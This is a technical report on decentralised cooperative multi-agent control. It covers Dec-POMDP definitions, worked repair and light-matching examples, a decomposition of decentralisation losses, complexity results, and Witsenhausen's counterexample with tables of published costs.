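# Decentralised policies in cooperative multi-agent control: shared costs, independent local actions and coordination limits

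## The control problem: one cost, several agents, separate decisions

In cooperative multi-agent control, several decision-makers, or agents, control a system together. The agents may be robots, routers, traffic lights or programs that each manage one server. They all try to minimise the average of a single number, the shared cost, but they observe different things. A policy is a rule that sets an agent's action for every situation the agent can meet. It is local, or decentralised, if it uses only that agent's own observations and past actions. A team using local policies can never do better than a single controller with access to all the agents' observations, and it often does worse.

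Economists began studying the problem in the 1950s as team theory, and control engineers took it up around 1970 as decentralised stochastic control. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) traces this history. Computer scientists later introduced the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which is now the usual starting point. According to Oliehoek and Amato's textbook *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (2016), researchers in control theory and artificial intelligence reached some of the same results independently.

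### Two failed machines

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A plant runs as long as at least one of its two machines works, and both have just failed. Agent 1 can repair machine 1 or wait, and agent 2 can repair machine 2 or wait. They choose at the same moment, without communicating. Repairing machine 1 costs 4 and repairing machine 2 costs 6. If neither agent repairs its machine, the plant stays idle, which costs 30.

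| Shared cost | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 waits** | 30 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 repairs** | 4 | 10 |

The game's structure comes from *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the same game with letters in place of the numbers. The best outcome is for agent 1 to repair and agent 2 to wait. But agent 1 cannot evaluate a repair without knowing what agent 2 does, because the repair saves 26 if agent 2 waits and wastes 4 if agent 2 also repairs.

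Real versions have more agents and more uncertainty. Hammar and Li (2026), in *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, study an online service that runs as many copies, or replicas, on separate servers. Each replica has an agent that decides at each step whether to restart it or wait. The agent cannot directly observe whether its replica is faulty, so it relies on a count of alerts. The shared cost increases for every faulty replica whose agent waits and every healthy replica whose agent restarts it. It also includes a disruption term that applies whenever the number of replicas that are faulty or needlessly restarting exceeds what the service tolerates. This term links the agents' decisions because a needless restart may do little harm or take the whole service down, depending on how many other replicas are out at that moment.

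Failures can also spread between replicas. In Hammar and Li's model, the probability that a healthy replica fails in the next step is a base probability multiplied by one plus the number of faulty replicas it depends on, with a maximum of 1. If the base probability is 5%, two faulty neighbours raise the risk to 15%. An agent that waits too long therefore raises the other agents' costs as well as its own replica's.

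### One controller

The general model builds on the single-agent case. At each time step the system is in some state, a description complete enough that knowing the past would not improve a forecast of the future. The agent takes an action and incurs a cost that depends on the state and the action. The system then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that the action influences. If the agent sees the state, this is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the agent's policy can be a table that maps states to actions. Because the transitions are random, a policy's cost varies from run to run, so the measure of a policy is its expected cost, the average over all possible runs weighted by their probabilities.

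Often the agent sees only a symptom of the state, such as a vibration reading or an alarm, and one reading may fit several states. The model is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the agent does better to use its history, the full list of its past actions and observations. A single agent can use Bayes' rule to condense this history into a belief, which gives a probability for each state and retains everything in the history that matters for the decision.

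### The Dec-POMDP

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, work that dates from 2000, extended the POMDP to several agents and gave the Dec-POMDP its name. The definition has changed little since. With a cost in place of a reward, and slightly different letters, the version in Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a tuple

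$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, C, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

together with a distribution $b_0$ over initial states, where:

- $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of agents.
- $S$ is the set of states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. A joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists what all agents do at the same moment.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the agents take joint action $a$.
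- $C(s, a)$ is the shared cost of joint action $a$ in state $s$. There is one such number, the same for everybody.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O(o \mid a, s')$ is the probability of the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With a finite horizon $\gamma$ can be 1; with an endless one it has to be smaller.

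One step runs as follows. Each agent picks its action from its own history. The actions together form the joint action, the team incurs the cost, and the state changes. The system then produces a joint observation, of which agent $i$ sees only its own part $o_i$. After $t$ steps, agent $i$'s history $h_i$ therefore lists the $t$ actions it has taken, each followed by the observation it received next.

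A local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after history $h_i$; a policy that never randomises puts probability 1 on one action. The joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is the set of all local policies taken together, and the probability of a joint action is the product of its parts:

$$\pi(a \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

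The task is to choose the local policies so as to minimise the expected total cost,

$$\min_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n} J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The same product formula appears at the start of current work such as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which is about agents that must cooperate with partners they never trained with.

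The repair example is about the smallest possible Dec-POMDP. It has one state (both machines down), one step and nothing to observe, so a local policy is a single choice between repairing and waiting.

The minimum is taken only over local policies, which is a severe restriction. Suppose that each of two agents gets one of two readings and then either repairs or waits. A central controller sees both readings and can choose any of the four joint actions for each of the four possible pairs, which gives $4^4 = 256$ deterministic plans. An agent that sees only its own reading has $2^2 = 4$ rules for choosing an action, so the two agents together have $4 \times 4 = 16$ plans. Each of the other 240 plans requires at least one agent to react to a reading that only its partner saw. Although there are fewer local plans, computing the best local policies exactly is, in the worst case, much harder than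 solving the central problem.

Oliehoek and Amato point out that an agent in a team cannot update a belief over states as a single agent would, because the probabilities in $T$ and $O$ refer to joint actions and joint observations, and the agent knows only its own part of each. In general, its policy therefore has to use its whole history. One exception is maintenance problems where each component wears out independently, for which Bhustali and colleagues let each agent keep a belief about its own component and act on that belief.

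In this definition, an agent does not see the cost while it acts unless the designer includes the cost in its observations. A cost can reveal something about the state, and Oliehoek and Amato want all information that reaches an agent to be explicit in its observations. Learning agents, however, usually do receive the cost during training. The definition also has no separate channel for messages. If one robot can mark a blackboard and another can see the mark, marking counts as an ordinary action and seeing the mark as an ordinary observation.

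In most of the learning literature, agents maximise a reward $R$, while control engineers minimise a cost $C$. The two problems are equivalent when $R(s,a) = -C(s,a)$. Written as rewards, the costs in the repair table become −4, −6, −10 and −30, and the best joint action has the largest reward, −4. The rest of this report uses costs, so lower is better.

### The same system with more information

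When every agent sees the whole state, the problem is a multi-agent MDP, which Boutilier described in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996). The agents still act separately, but a designer can solve the problem as though one controller chose every action. The solution is a table that maps each state to a joint action. Each agent receives a copy, looks up the current state and carries out its own part of the joint action. Since all agents look up the same state in the same table, their actions fit together, and splitting the plan among them does not worsen performance.

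If the state is hidden but the agents share their observations and actions instantly and without errors, the problem is a multi-agent POMDP. All agents can then compute the same belief about the state and use it as they would use the state.

| Model | Who acts | What an action may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | one controller | the state |
| POMDP | one controller | the controller's history, or its belief |
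| Multi-agent MDP | several agents | the state, which all agents see |
| Multi-agent POMDP | several agents | the pooled histories of all agents |
| Dec-POMDP | several agents | the agent's own history |

A multi-agent POMDP and a Dec-POMDP can have the same tuple. They share an underlying model but differ in their policies and histories, as Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) write in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*. Even with the same machines, failure probabilities and costs, one team may have to incur a higher cost than another because its members know less when they act. The information structure specifies who knows what and when, and the tuple alone does not determine it.

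### Why decentralise, and what "cooperative" assumes

A central controller is never worse in theory, but designers may do without one partly because of the number of joint actions it must consider. The components that Bhustali and colleagues model allow three actions each (do nothing, repair, inspect), so ten agents have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint actions at every step. The largest system of Hammar and Li has 70 replicas with two choices each, which gives $2^{70}$, or about $10^{21}$, joint actions. Agents can reduce this search without having to act on private information. In *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2019) has them choose one after another, each knowing the choices before it. Ten agents with three actions each then compare 30 options per step instead of 59,049, and the result is still at least as good as the policy the method starts from. But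 every agent must see the full state and hear from its predecessors, which many systems cannot provide. Links may be slow, lossy or intermittent. Two robots that push a box together, an example from Bernstein and colleagues, lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate. A central computer for a city's traffic lights needs expensive cabling, and the lights stop working if it fails.

The word "cooperative" describes the agents' goal and little else. Radner (2018), in his entry on teams in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and may act on different information. The economist Groves observes that the standard team problem has no incentive problem because the agents have no conflict of interest, so none can gain by shirking or by misleading the others. "Common beliefs" means that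 the agents work from the same model of the system. They may still know different facts, be unable to talk, have different abilities or settle on different plans. If both repairs in the example cost 4, there would be two equally good plans, and two agents who each picked one on their own might both repair or both wait. The common goal still matters, because if each agent has its own cost, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game, in which "the lowest cost for the team" no longer has a meaning and the analyst has to look for equilibria.

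### Four costs and the gaps between them

When a decentralised team does badly, the bare figure gives no hint of the cause. It helps to place four expected costs in rising order:

1. The central optimum $J_C$ is the lowest cost that one controller could reach if it saw everything the agents see.
2. The team optimum $J_T$ is the lowest cost that any set of local policies can reach.
3. The best cost in the class, $J_\Pi$, is the lowest cost within the kind of local policy that the designer has decided to allow, written $\Pi$.
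4. The learned cost $J(\hat\pi)$ is what the policies that come out of training, $\hat\pi$, actually cost.

The order cannot be otherwise. A central controller can imitate any set of local policies, since it sees each agent's history and can work out what that agent would do. The allowed policies are a selection from all local policies, and the learned ones are a single member of that selection. Each step down the list narrows the choice, and a minimum over fewer options is never lower:

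$$J_C \le J_T \le J_\Pi \le J(\hat\pi).$$

The central controller in this comparison receives the agents' observations, not the true state. A controller with access to the state could achieve an even lower cost, but the gap between its cost and the team's would include the effect of sensor noise that the agents could not remove by sharing information.

The team's excess cost over the central optimum, $J(\hat\pi) - J_C$, is the sum of the information loss $J_T - J_C$, the policy-class loss $J_\Pi - J_T$ and the learning loss $J(\hat\pi) - J_\Pi$. Dividing this excess by $J_C$ gives the percentage that Bhustali and colleagues call the price of decentralisation. The three-part division is used here for convenience and is not an established scheme.

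The repair example illustrates each loss. In its original form, neither agent has private observations, so the information loss is zero and the team optimum equals the central optimum, 4. If training leads agent 2 to repair and agent 1 to wait, the cost is 6, which includes a learning loss of 2. Now suppose the designer requires both agents to take the same fixed action, without randomising. Their best option is for both to repair, which has a cost of 10 and therefore a policy-class loss of 6. If training under that rule ends with both waiting, it adds a learning loss of 20.

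A small change to the example shows the effect of information loss. Suppose a coin toss decides which agent's repair costs 4 and which costs 6, and only agent 1 sees the result. A central controller always orders the lower-cost repair, so the cost is always 4. Agent 2 cannot know when its own repair is the lower-cost one. If it always waits, agent 1 has to repair every time, at an average cost of 5. If it always repairs, the average is again at least 5, and no other pair of local policies brings it below 5.

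| Case | Central optimum | Team optimum | Best in class | Learned cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any local policies; agent 1 repairs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Any local policies; agent 2 repairs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| One fixed action for both; both repair | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 150% |
| One fixed action for both; both wait | 4 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 650% |
| Only agent 1 sees which repair is cheap; agent 1 always repairs | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25% |

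Keeping the losses separate matters because they have different remedies. Better training, such as training that uses joint information the agents will not have when they act, can reduce learning loss but not the 25% in the last row, where the policies are already the best possible. Only a change in the information structure, such as a message from agent 1 or a second sensor, would reduce that figure.

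Designers choose the policy class, and they often accept some policy-class loss on purpose. Sinha and colleagues study agents with a fixed number of memory states. They note that this class may not contain the team optimum, but that its best policy is still worth finding when hardware is limited. In their experiments, more memory brought better results. In the extreme case, a policy reacts only to the latest observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, though they do well in some simpler problems. Loss from forgetting is policy-class loss rather than a result of missing information, because the agent received the observation but the form of its policy discarded it.

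In practice these categories are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A neural network of a given size can represent some policies and not others, so its limits are, strictly speaking, a matter of class. But nobody knows the best setting of its weights, so an experimenter who sees a poor result can seldom tell whether the network was too small or the training too weak. Bhustali and colleagues write that their price can arise from the restrictions on information and control and also from the learning algorithm's approximation and optimisation errors, and they measure the combined effect. To separate the parts, they would need the team optimum as well as the central one, and their solver could compute even a near-optimal central benchmark only for systems of up to four components.

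## Private information: what local policies cannot achieve, and why the best ones are hard to find

Of the four costs, the team optimum is usually the hardest to compute. In very small problems, though, a little arithmetic gives it exactly.

### Who knows what, and when

An information structure specifies which observations and past actions each agent may use each time it acts. In *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025) allow this information to be any part of what all the agents have observed and done so far. Two agents may therefore have quite different information, and an agent may lose access to information it had a step earlier.

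A team is static if no action influences what any agent observes, and dynamic otherwise. The repair problem with the coin toss, which tells only agent 1 whose repair is cheap, is static. Both agents choose at the same moment, so agent 1's action cannot influence what agent 2 observes.

In a variant of this problem, agent 2 chooses after agent 1 and first checks whether machine 1 is running. The idle cost of 30 applies only if both machines are still down after agent 2's turn. Agent 1 can then repair its machine if that is the cheap repair and otherwise wait, while agent 2 repairs its own machine whenever it finds machine 1 down. The team always makes the cheap repair, and the cost falls from 5 to 4. Agent 2 never sees the toss but can infer the result from agent 1's action, an effect control theorists call signalling.

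Signalling only works if agent 2 can read the signal. Suppose agent 2's check gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$. When agent 1 has the cheap repair, a wrong reading makes agent 2 carry out a needless repair at a cost of 6, so the expected cost is $4 + 6\varepsilon$. When agent 2 has the cheap repair, a wrong reading leaves the plant idle, and the expected cost is $4(1-\varepsilon) + 30\varepsilon = 4 + 26\varepsilon$. The average expected cost is $4 + 16\varepsilon$. If agent 1 always repairs and agent 2 always waits, the average is 5. Signalling is therefore worthwhile only if the error rate is below 1/16, or 6.25%.

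| What agent 2 knows when it chooses | Central optimum | Team optimum | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the toss or machine 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Whether machine 1 runs, with 10% errors | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Whether machine 1 runs, with 2% errors | 4 | 4.32 | 0.32 |
| Whether machine 1 runs, without errors | 4 | 4 | 0 |

### Two lights

In the repair problem, one agent knows something the other doesn't, but information loss can also arise when each agent knows half of what matters. Suppose that each of two agents sees a private light, which is on with probability one half, independently of the other. Each agent then chooses action 0 or action 1. They must choose different actions if both lights are on and the same action otherwise. The cost is 1 if they fail and 0 if they succeed.

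A central controller sees both lights and never fails. For the team, a deterministic local policy consists of two numbers: the action the agent takes when its light is off and the action it takes when its light is on. Call them $x_{\text{off}}$ and $x_{\text{on}}$ for agent 1, and $y_{\text{off}}$ and $y_{\text{on}}$ for agent 2. Two actions are the same exactly when their sum is even, so a team that never fails needs all of the following:

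- $x_{\text{off}} + y_{\text{off}}$ is even,
- $x_{\text{off}} + y_{\text{on}}$ is even,
- $x_{\text{on}} + y_{\text{off}}$ is even,
- $x_{\text{on}} + y_{\text{on}}$ is odd.

Each of the four numbers appears twice across the four sums, so the sums must add up to an even total. But the requirements make three of the sums even and one odd, which gives an odd total. So no choice of the four numbers meets all the requirements, and every pair of local policies fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases. The expected cost is therefore at least 0.25. The agents can achieve this minimum by always choosing action 0, which fails only when both lights are on.

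Randomising does not lower the cost, even if both agents see the same coin toss before they choose. A randomised pair of policies is a mixture of deterministic pairs, each with a cost of at least 0.25, so the mixture's cost is at least 0.25. The team optimum is therefore 0.25, compared with a central optimum of 0.

### Counting the policies

With two lights there are only 16 pairs of deterministic policies, and a program can try them all. The number grows very quickly once the agents act more than once, because an agent may react to its whole history. A deterministic policy needs one entry for each sequence of observations the agent might have received. It needs no separate entries for the agent's own past actions, since the policy itself determines them. If an agent can receive $|\Omega_i|$ different observations and acts $H$ times, the number of such sequences is

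$$1 + |\Omega_i| + |\Omega_i|^2 + \dots + |\Omega_i|^{H-1} = \frac{|\Omega_i|^H - 1}{|\Omega_i| - 1},$$

and the number of deterministic policies is $|A_i|$ raised to that power.

If two agents each have two actions and two observations, then over a horizon of 4 each agent can meet $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ histories and so has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ policies. Together they have $2^{30}$, or about a billion, joint policies. One more step raises the number of histories to 31 and the number of joint policies to $2^{62}$, about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. The number of histories is exponential in the horizon, and the number of policies is exponential in the number of histories.

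These counts alone do not explain the difficulty. A central controller for the same problem has four joint actions and 85 joint histories, which gives $4^{85}$ plans, about $10^{51}$. This is far more than the team has, but the central problem is easier because the controller can work backwards. It picks the best last action for each complete history, then the best action before that for each shorter history, and so on. It evaluates only 340 options in all, four at each history.

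A team has no such order to work in, because the best last action for agent 1 depends on what agent 2 will do, and agent 1 does not know which history agent 2 has had. Agent 1 has to average over agent 2's possible histories, using the action that agent 2's policy prescribes for each. But the best entries in agent 2's policy depend in the same way on agent 1's policy. Changing one entry can therefore alter the best choice for many others, including entries that are never used in the same run.

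### How hard the problem is

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this difficulty in general. They studied the problem of deciding whether a given finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy whose expected cost is at most a given number $K$. They showed that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a horizon no longer than the number of states.

NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. A problem is complete for the class if it is in the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. NEXP provably contains problems that no algorithm can solve in polynomial time, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP, whether or not P equals NP. Most complexity theorists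 also expect the hardest problems in NEXP to take more than exponential time. The corresponding question for a finite-horizon MDP is solvable in polynomial time. For a finite-horizon POMDP it is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is contained in NEXP.

The proof resembles the two-lights example. It starts from the puzzle of whether an enormous square board can be tiled so that neighbouring tiles always match. The puzzle's description is short, because it gives only the board's side length in binary and the list of permitted neighbours, but the board has exponentially many squares. In the Dec-POMDP built from this puzzle, each agent receives the coordinates of one square, bit by bit, and then names a tile. The agents fail if they name different tiles for the same square or mismatched tiles for neighbouring squares. Since neither knows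 which square the other has received, they can be sure of success only if their policies encode one correct tiling of the whole board. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

The result holds even when the agents' observations together reveal the state exactly. The problem is so hard because the information is divided among the agents, and better sensors do not remove that division. Tsitsiklis and Athans showed in 1985 that even the one-step problem, in which each of two agents receives one of many readings and picks an action, is NP-hard.

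Settling for an approximate answer does not help in the worst case either, because finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the optimum is also NEXP-hard (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003). For problems with continuous observations and actions, *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2017) shows that under mild conditions a designer can replace the continuous quantities with a finite grid and come as close to the team optimum as desired. This does not contradict the hardness result, because the paper's result does not limit the size of the grid or the time needed to solve the problem on it.

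All of these statements are about the worst case. A particular maintenance or routing problem may have features that make it much easier, and much of the theory is about identifying those features. Before turning to them, here is a problem that has none of the obvious sources of difficulty and is still unsolved.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In the 1960s control engineers had a very satisfactory theory for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. For a single controller with a perfect memory, the best rule is linear, meaning that each action is a weighted sum of the readings. It was natural to expect the same of teams. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a problem with just two decisions in which it fails:

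1. The initial state $X_0$ is a number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Agent 1 sees $X_0$ exactly and adds $U_1$ to it, which gives $X_1 = X_0 + U_1$. This costs $k^2 U_1^2$.
3. Agent 2 sees $Y = X_1 + N$, where $N$ is noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It subtracts $U_2$ from the state at no charge.
4. What remains, $X_2 = X_1 - U_2$, costs $X_2^2$.

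The shared cost to minimise is therefore

$$J = k^2\,\mathbb{E}[U_1^2] + \mathbb{E}[(X_1 - U_2)^2].$$

Agent 1 knows the state but incurs a cost for changing it, while Agent 2 can change it at no cost but observes it only with noise. A central controller would remember $X_0$, do nothing at the first step and subtract $X_0$ at the second, for a cost of 0. The loss from decentralisation is therefore the team's entire cost, and it can't be expressed as a percentage of the central optimum because that optimum is zero.

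Once agent 1's rule is fixed, agent 2's best rule is to subtract the expected value of $X_1$ given its reading $Y$. The only difficulty is finding agent 1's rule, because agent 1's action both moves the state and determines what agent 2 will see. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, describe the resulting incentive to encode information about $X_0$ in the action. Agent 1 does not have to make $X_1$ small if agent 2 can easily recognise its value from $Y$.

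#### The best linear rule

Researchers usually compare methods at $k = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 5$. If agent 1 does nothing, agent 2 has to estimate a widely spread state from a noisy reading, and the average squared error is $25/26$, or about 0.9615. If agent 1 cancels the state completely, its effort adds $0.04 \times 25 = 1$ to the shared cost.

A linear rule lies between these extremes. It multiplies the state by some factor $\alpha$, so that $X_1 = \alpha X_0$, and the total cost is

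$$J(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + 0.04}.$$

The minimum occurs where $\alpha(1-\alpha) = 0.04$. At such a point the fraction simplifies to $\alpha$, so the cost is $(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha = 1 - \alpha(1-\alpha) = 0.96$. Adding a constant to the rule, which makes it affine, does not lower the cost. Some published values differ slightly. Mehmetoglu, Akyol and Rose (2014) list 0.9619 in *A Deterministic Annealing Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, and Telsang and colleagues give 0.9587, an average over 600,000 random samples. Lu and Li (2026) recomputed the figure in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* and also obtained 0.96.

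Two values of $\alpha$ satisfy the condition, about 0.958 and about 0.042. Agent 1 can leave the state almost unchanged or remove almost all of it, and both cost exactly 0.96. Halfway between them, at $\alpha = 0.5$, the cost is about 1.11. So even among linear rules, the cost has two separate local minima, and a search that only moves to lower costs ends at whichever is nearer.

#### Rules with steps

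In Witsenhausen's alternative, agent 1 moves every positive state to $+5$ and every negative state to $-5$. Agent 2 then only has to distinguish two states that are ten noise standard deviations apart, so it almost never confuses them, and its expected error falls to about 0.00002. The cost of agent 1's effort is 0.4042, and the total cost is 0.4043, less than half that of the best linear rule.

Bansal and Başar reduced the effort by moving the levels to about $\pm 3.99$, the average distance of the initial state from zero, which lowers the total cost to 0.3650. Using more levels reduces the effort much more. If the state starts at 12, agent 1 must move it by 7 under Witsenhausen's two-level policy, at a cost of $0.04 \times 49 = 1.96$. Lee, Lau and Ho used seven levels, at 0, $\pm 6.5$, $\pm 13.2$ and $\pm 19.9$, so agent 1 only has to move the state from 12 to 13.2, at a cost of about 0.06.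 Neighbouring levels are still more than six noise standard deviations apart.

In the best rules found so far, each step slopes slightly. Zhao, Le Treust and Oechtering (2025), in *Low-Power Optimal Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample*, explain this slope as a compromise. A flat step makes agent 2's estimate as accurate as possible, but a sloped one saves agent 1 the effort of removing every small difference between states.

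Kron and colleagues found such a rule without assuming steps in advance. Their program improved each agent's rule in turn while holding the other's fixed. It started with a high value of $k$, at which agent 1 should do almost nothing, and gradually lowered $k$ to 0.2. Steps appeared when $k$ reached 0.4 to 0.6. The final rule had eight sloped levels and a cost of 0.166925. Mehmetoglu and colleagues later found a rule with ten levels and a cost of 0.166923. The lowest published cost is 0.166897, from Tseng's *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019), which describes the rule as very close to one that Tseng and Tang had found in 2017. Such small differences may be due as much to the numerical integration as to the rules.

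| What agent 1 does | Agent 1's effort | Remaining error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule, $\alpha \approx 0.958$ | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.9600 |
| Two levels at ±5 | 0.4042 | 0.00002 | 0.4043 |
| Two levels at ±3.99 | 0.3634 | 0.0016 | 0.3650 |
| Seven sloped levels | 0.1319 | 0.0354 | 0.1673 |
| Eight sloped levels, Kron and colleagues | 0.1348 | 0.0321 | 0.1669 |

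Restricting the agents to linear rules therefore causes a policy-class loss of at least 0.79, almost five times the cost of the best known rule. Mitter and Sahai showed in 1999 that the ratio can be arbitrarily large for other values of $k$ and $\sigma$.

#### What remains unknown

The exact team optimum at these values is unknown. *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample* (2010) gives a lower bound on the cost and compares it with the cost of simple rules that use evenly spaced levels. Numerically, the rules' cost was at most 8 times the lower bound over all values of $k$ and $\sigma$. This guarantee is coarse, but linear rules have no comparable one.

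Lu and Li have now determined exactly when a linear rule is best. If $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, it always is. For larger $\sigma$ there is a threshold

$$k_c = (2-q)\sqrt{1-q^2}, \quad \text{where } q \text{ between 0 and 1 solves } \sigma^2 q(2-q)(1+q)^2 = 1.$$

Linear rules are optimal if $k$ is at or above the threshold, and every optimal rule is nonlinear if $k$ is below it. At $\sigma = 5$ the threshold is about 1.98, so the usual test case, with $k = 0.2$, is well below it. When agent 1's effort is penalised heavily enough, signalling no longer reduces the shared cost. Similarly, signalling stops helping in the repair problem once agent 2 misreads machine 1 too often.

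Earlier numerical work was less consistent. At $k = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, Telsang and colleagues could not distinguish the best rule they found from a linear one, although the optimum there must be nonlinear because $k$ is below the threshold of about 1.57. Zhao and colleagues concluded from simulations that linear rules are never optimal when the variance of the initial state is ten times that of the noise, but Lu and Li proved that in that case they are optimal from about $k = 1.95$ upwards. Simulations are not very informative near the threshold because the gains from nonlinear rules can be tiny. Lu and Li's search found an improvement on the linear rule at only 39 of the 106 points it tested below the threshold, and they note that such a search may miss gains confined to rare, extreme initial states.

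They also proved that below the threshold no optimal rule for agent 1 consists of finitely many polynomial pieces. As the initial state grows, the ratio of $X_1$ to $X_0$ keeps rising and falling and never settles. So none of the step rules in the table, nor any other rule with finitely many straight steps, is exactly optimal, though their costs may still be extremely close to the optimum.

The same difficulty arises in longer problems. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, study a chain of controllers. The first observes the initial state exactly, while each later one receives only a noisy reading of the current state and has no access to earlier observations. Every action except the last therefore both controls the state and signals information to later controllers. If all controllers but the last must use linear rules,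 the benefit of signalling tends to zero as the spread of the initial state grows without bound. In the two-stage case at the usual test values, a two-level rule again outperforms the best of these linear policies.

### When an agent has nothing to signal

In Witsenhausen's problem, agent 1's action affects what agent 2 observes, but agent 2 does not know what agent 1 knew. Ho and Chu showed in 1972 that the difficulty does not arise if a team avoids this combination. Such a team has a partially nested information structure, which means that whenever one agent's action can affect another agent's observation, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it acted.

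This works because the agents know each other's policies, so if agent 2 also has all of agent 1's information, it can work out what agent 1 did and subtract the effect from its own reading. The remainder does not depend on agent 1's action, which makes the dynamic team equivalent to a static one. With linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the best policies are then linear, by a theorem of Radner's. Agent 1 has no reason to distort its action to signal, because agent 2 already knows anything the action could reveal. In the repair problem, telling agent 2 the result of the toss would have this effect. Agent 2 could then make the cheap repair itself or leave it to agent 1 without having to look at machine 1.

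Partial nesting also covers teams whose members share all their information with a one-step delay, provided that an action takes at least one step to affect anyone else's readings. By the time an agent observes the effect of another agent's action, it has received the information that action was based on. With longer delays, an agent can observe the effect before it receives that information, so this argument no longer holds.

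Telsang and colleagues turn even Witsenhausen's problem into a static one by changing the probability measure. Under the new measure, agent 2's reading is pure noise that agent 1 cannot influence, and each outcome is given a weight in the cost to compensate. But the weight depends on agent 1's action, so the new cost is no longer quadratic and Radner's theorem does not apply.

Quadratic invariance, which Rotkowitz and Lall introduced in 2006, gives a test for a related property. It applies to linear systems with linear controllers. Let the matrix $G$ describe how actions affect readings, and let $K$ describe how the agents turn readings into actions. The information structure forces some entries of $K$ to be zero: if agent 2 does not receive reading 1, the corresponding entry must vanish. Because actions change later readings, which lead to further actions, the full response of the actions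 to a disturbance is

$$Q = K + KGK + KGKGK + \dots$$

The structure is quadratically invariant if $KGK$ has zeros in the required places for every permitted $K$. All the later terms then have these zeros too, so the designer can search for $Q$ instead of $K$ under the same restrictions. This search is much easier because the cost is a convex function of $Q$. It has a single valley, unlike the cost of linear rules in Witsenhausen's problem, and standard software can find the minimum.

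For example, suppose agent 1's action affects reading 2 but agent 2's action does not affect reading 1. If each agent uses only its own reading, the test fails. Agent 1 reacts to reading 1, its action changes reading 2, and agent 2 reacts to that change, so agent 2's action depends indirectly on reading 1, which it is not supposed to use. If agent 2 also receives reading 1, this dependence is permitted and the test succeeds. More generally, the condition holds when information travels between agents at least as fast as the effects of their actions travel through the system. Quadratic invariance alone makes the best linear controller easy to find, but it does not rule out a better nonlinear one.

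### When the agents do not affect each other's part of the system

Another helpful structure requires no exchange of information. The state has one part for each agent, and the parts start out independent of each other. Each agent sees its own part exactly, and its actions affect only that part. The agents then interact only through the shared cost. For example, two maintenance teams might work at separate sites for a company that loses money only if both sites are down. In 2004, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues developed an exact method for such problems, which they called transition-independent.

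In such a problem, an agent's history gives no information about its partner's state or actions. Agent 1's forecast of them depends only on the time and on agent 2's policy. Agent 1 can therefore ignore its past states and choose its action using only its current state and the time. If it has two possible states and two possible actions, and acts four times, there are $2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30$ possible histories and so $2^{30}$ policies. A policy that uses only the current state and the time has $2 \times 4 = 8$ entries, which reduces the number of policies to $2^8 = 256$.

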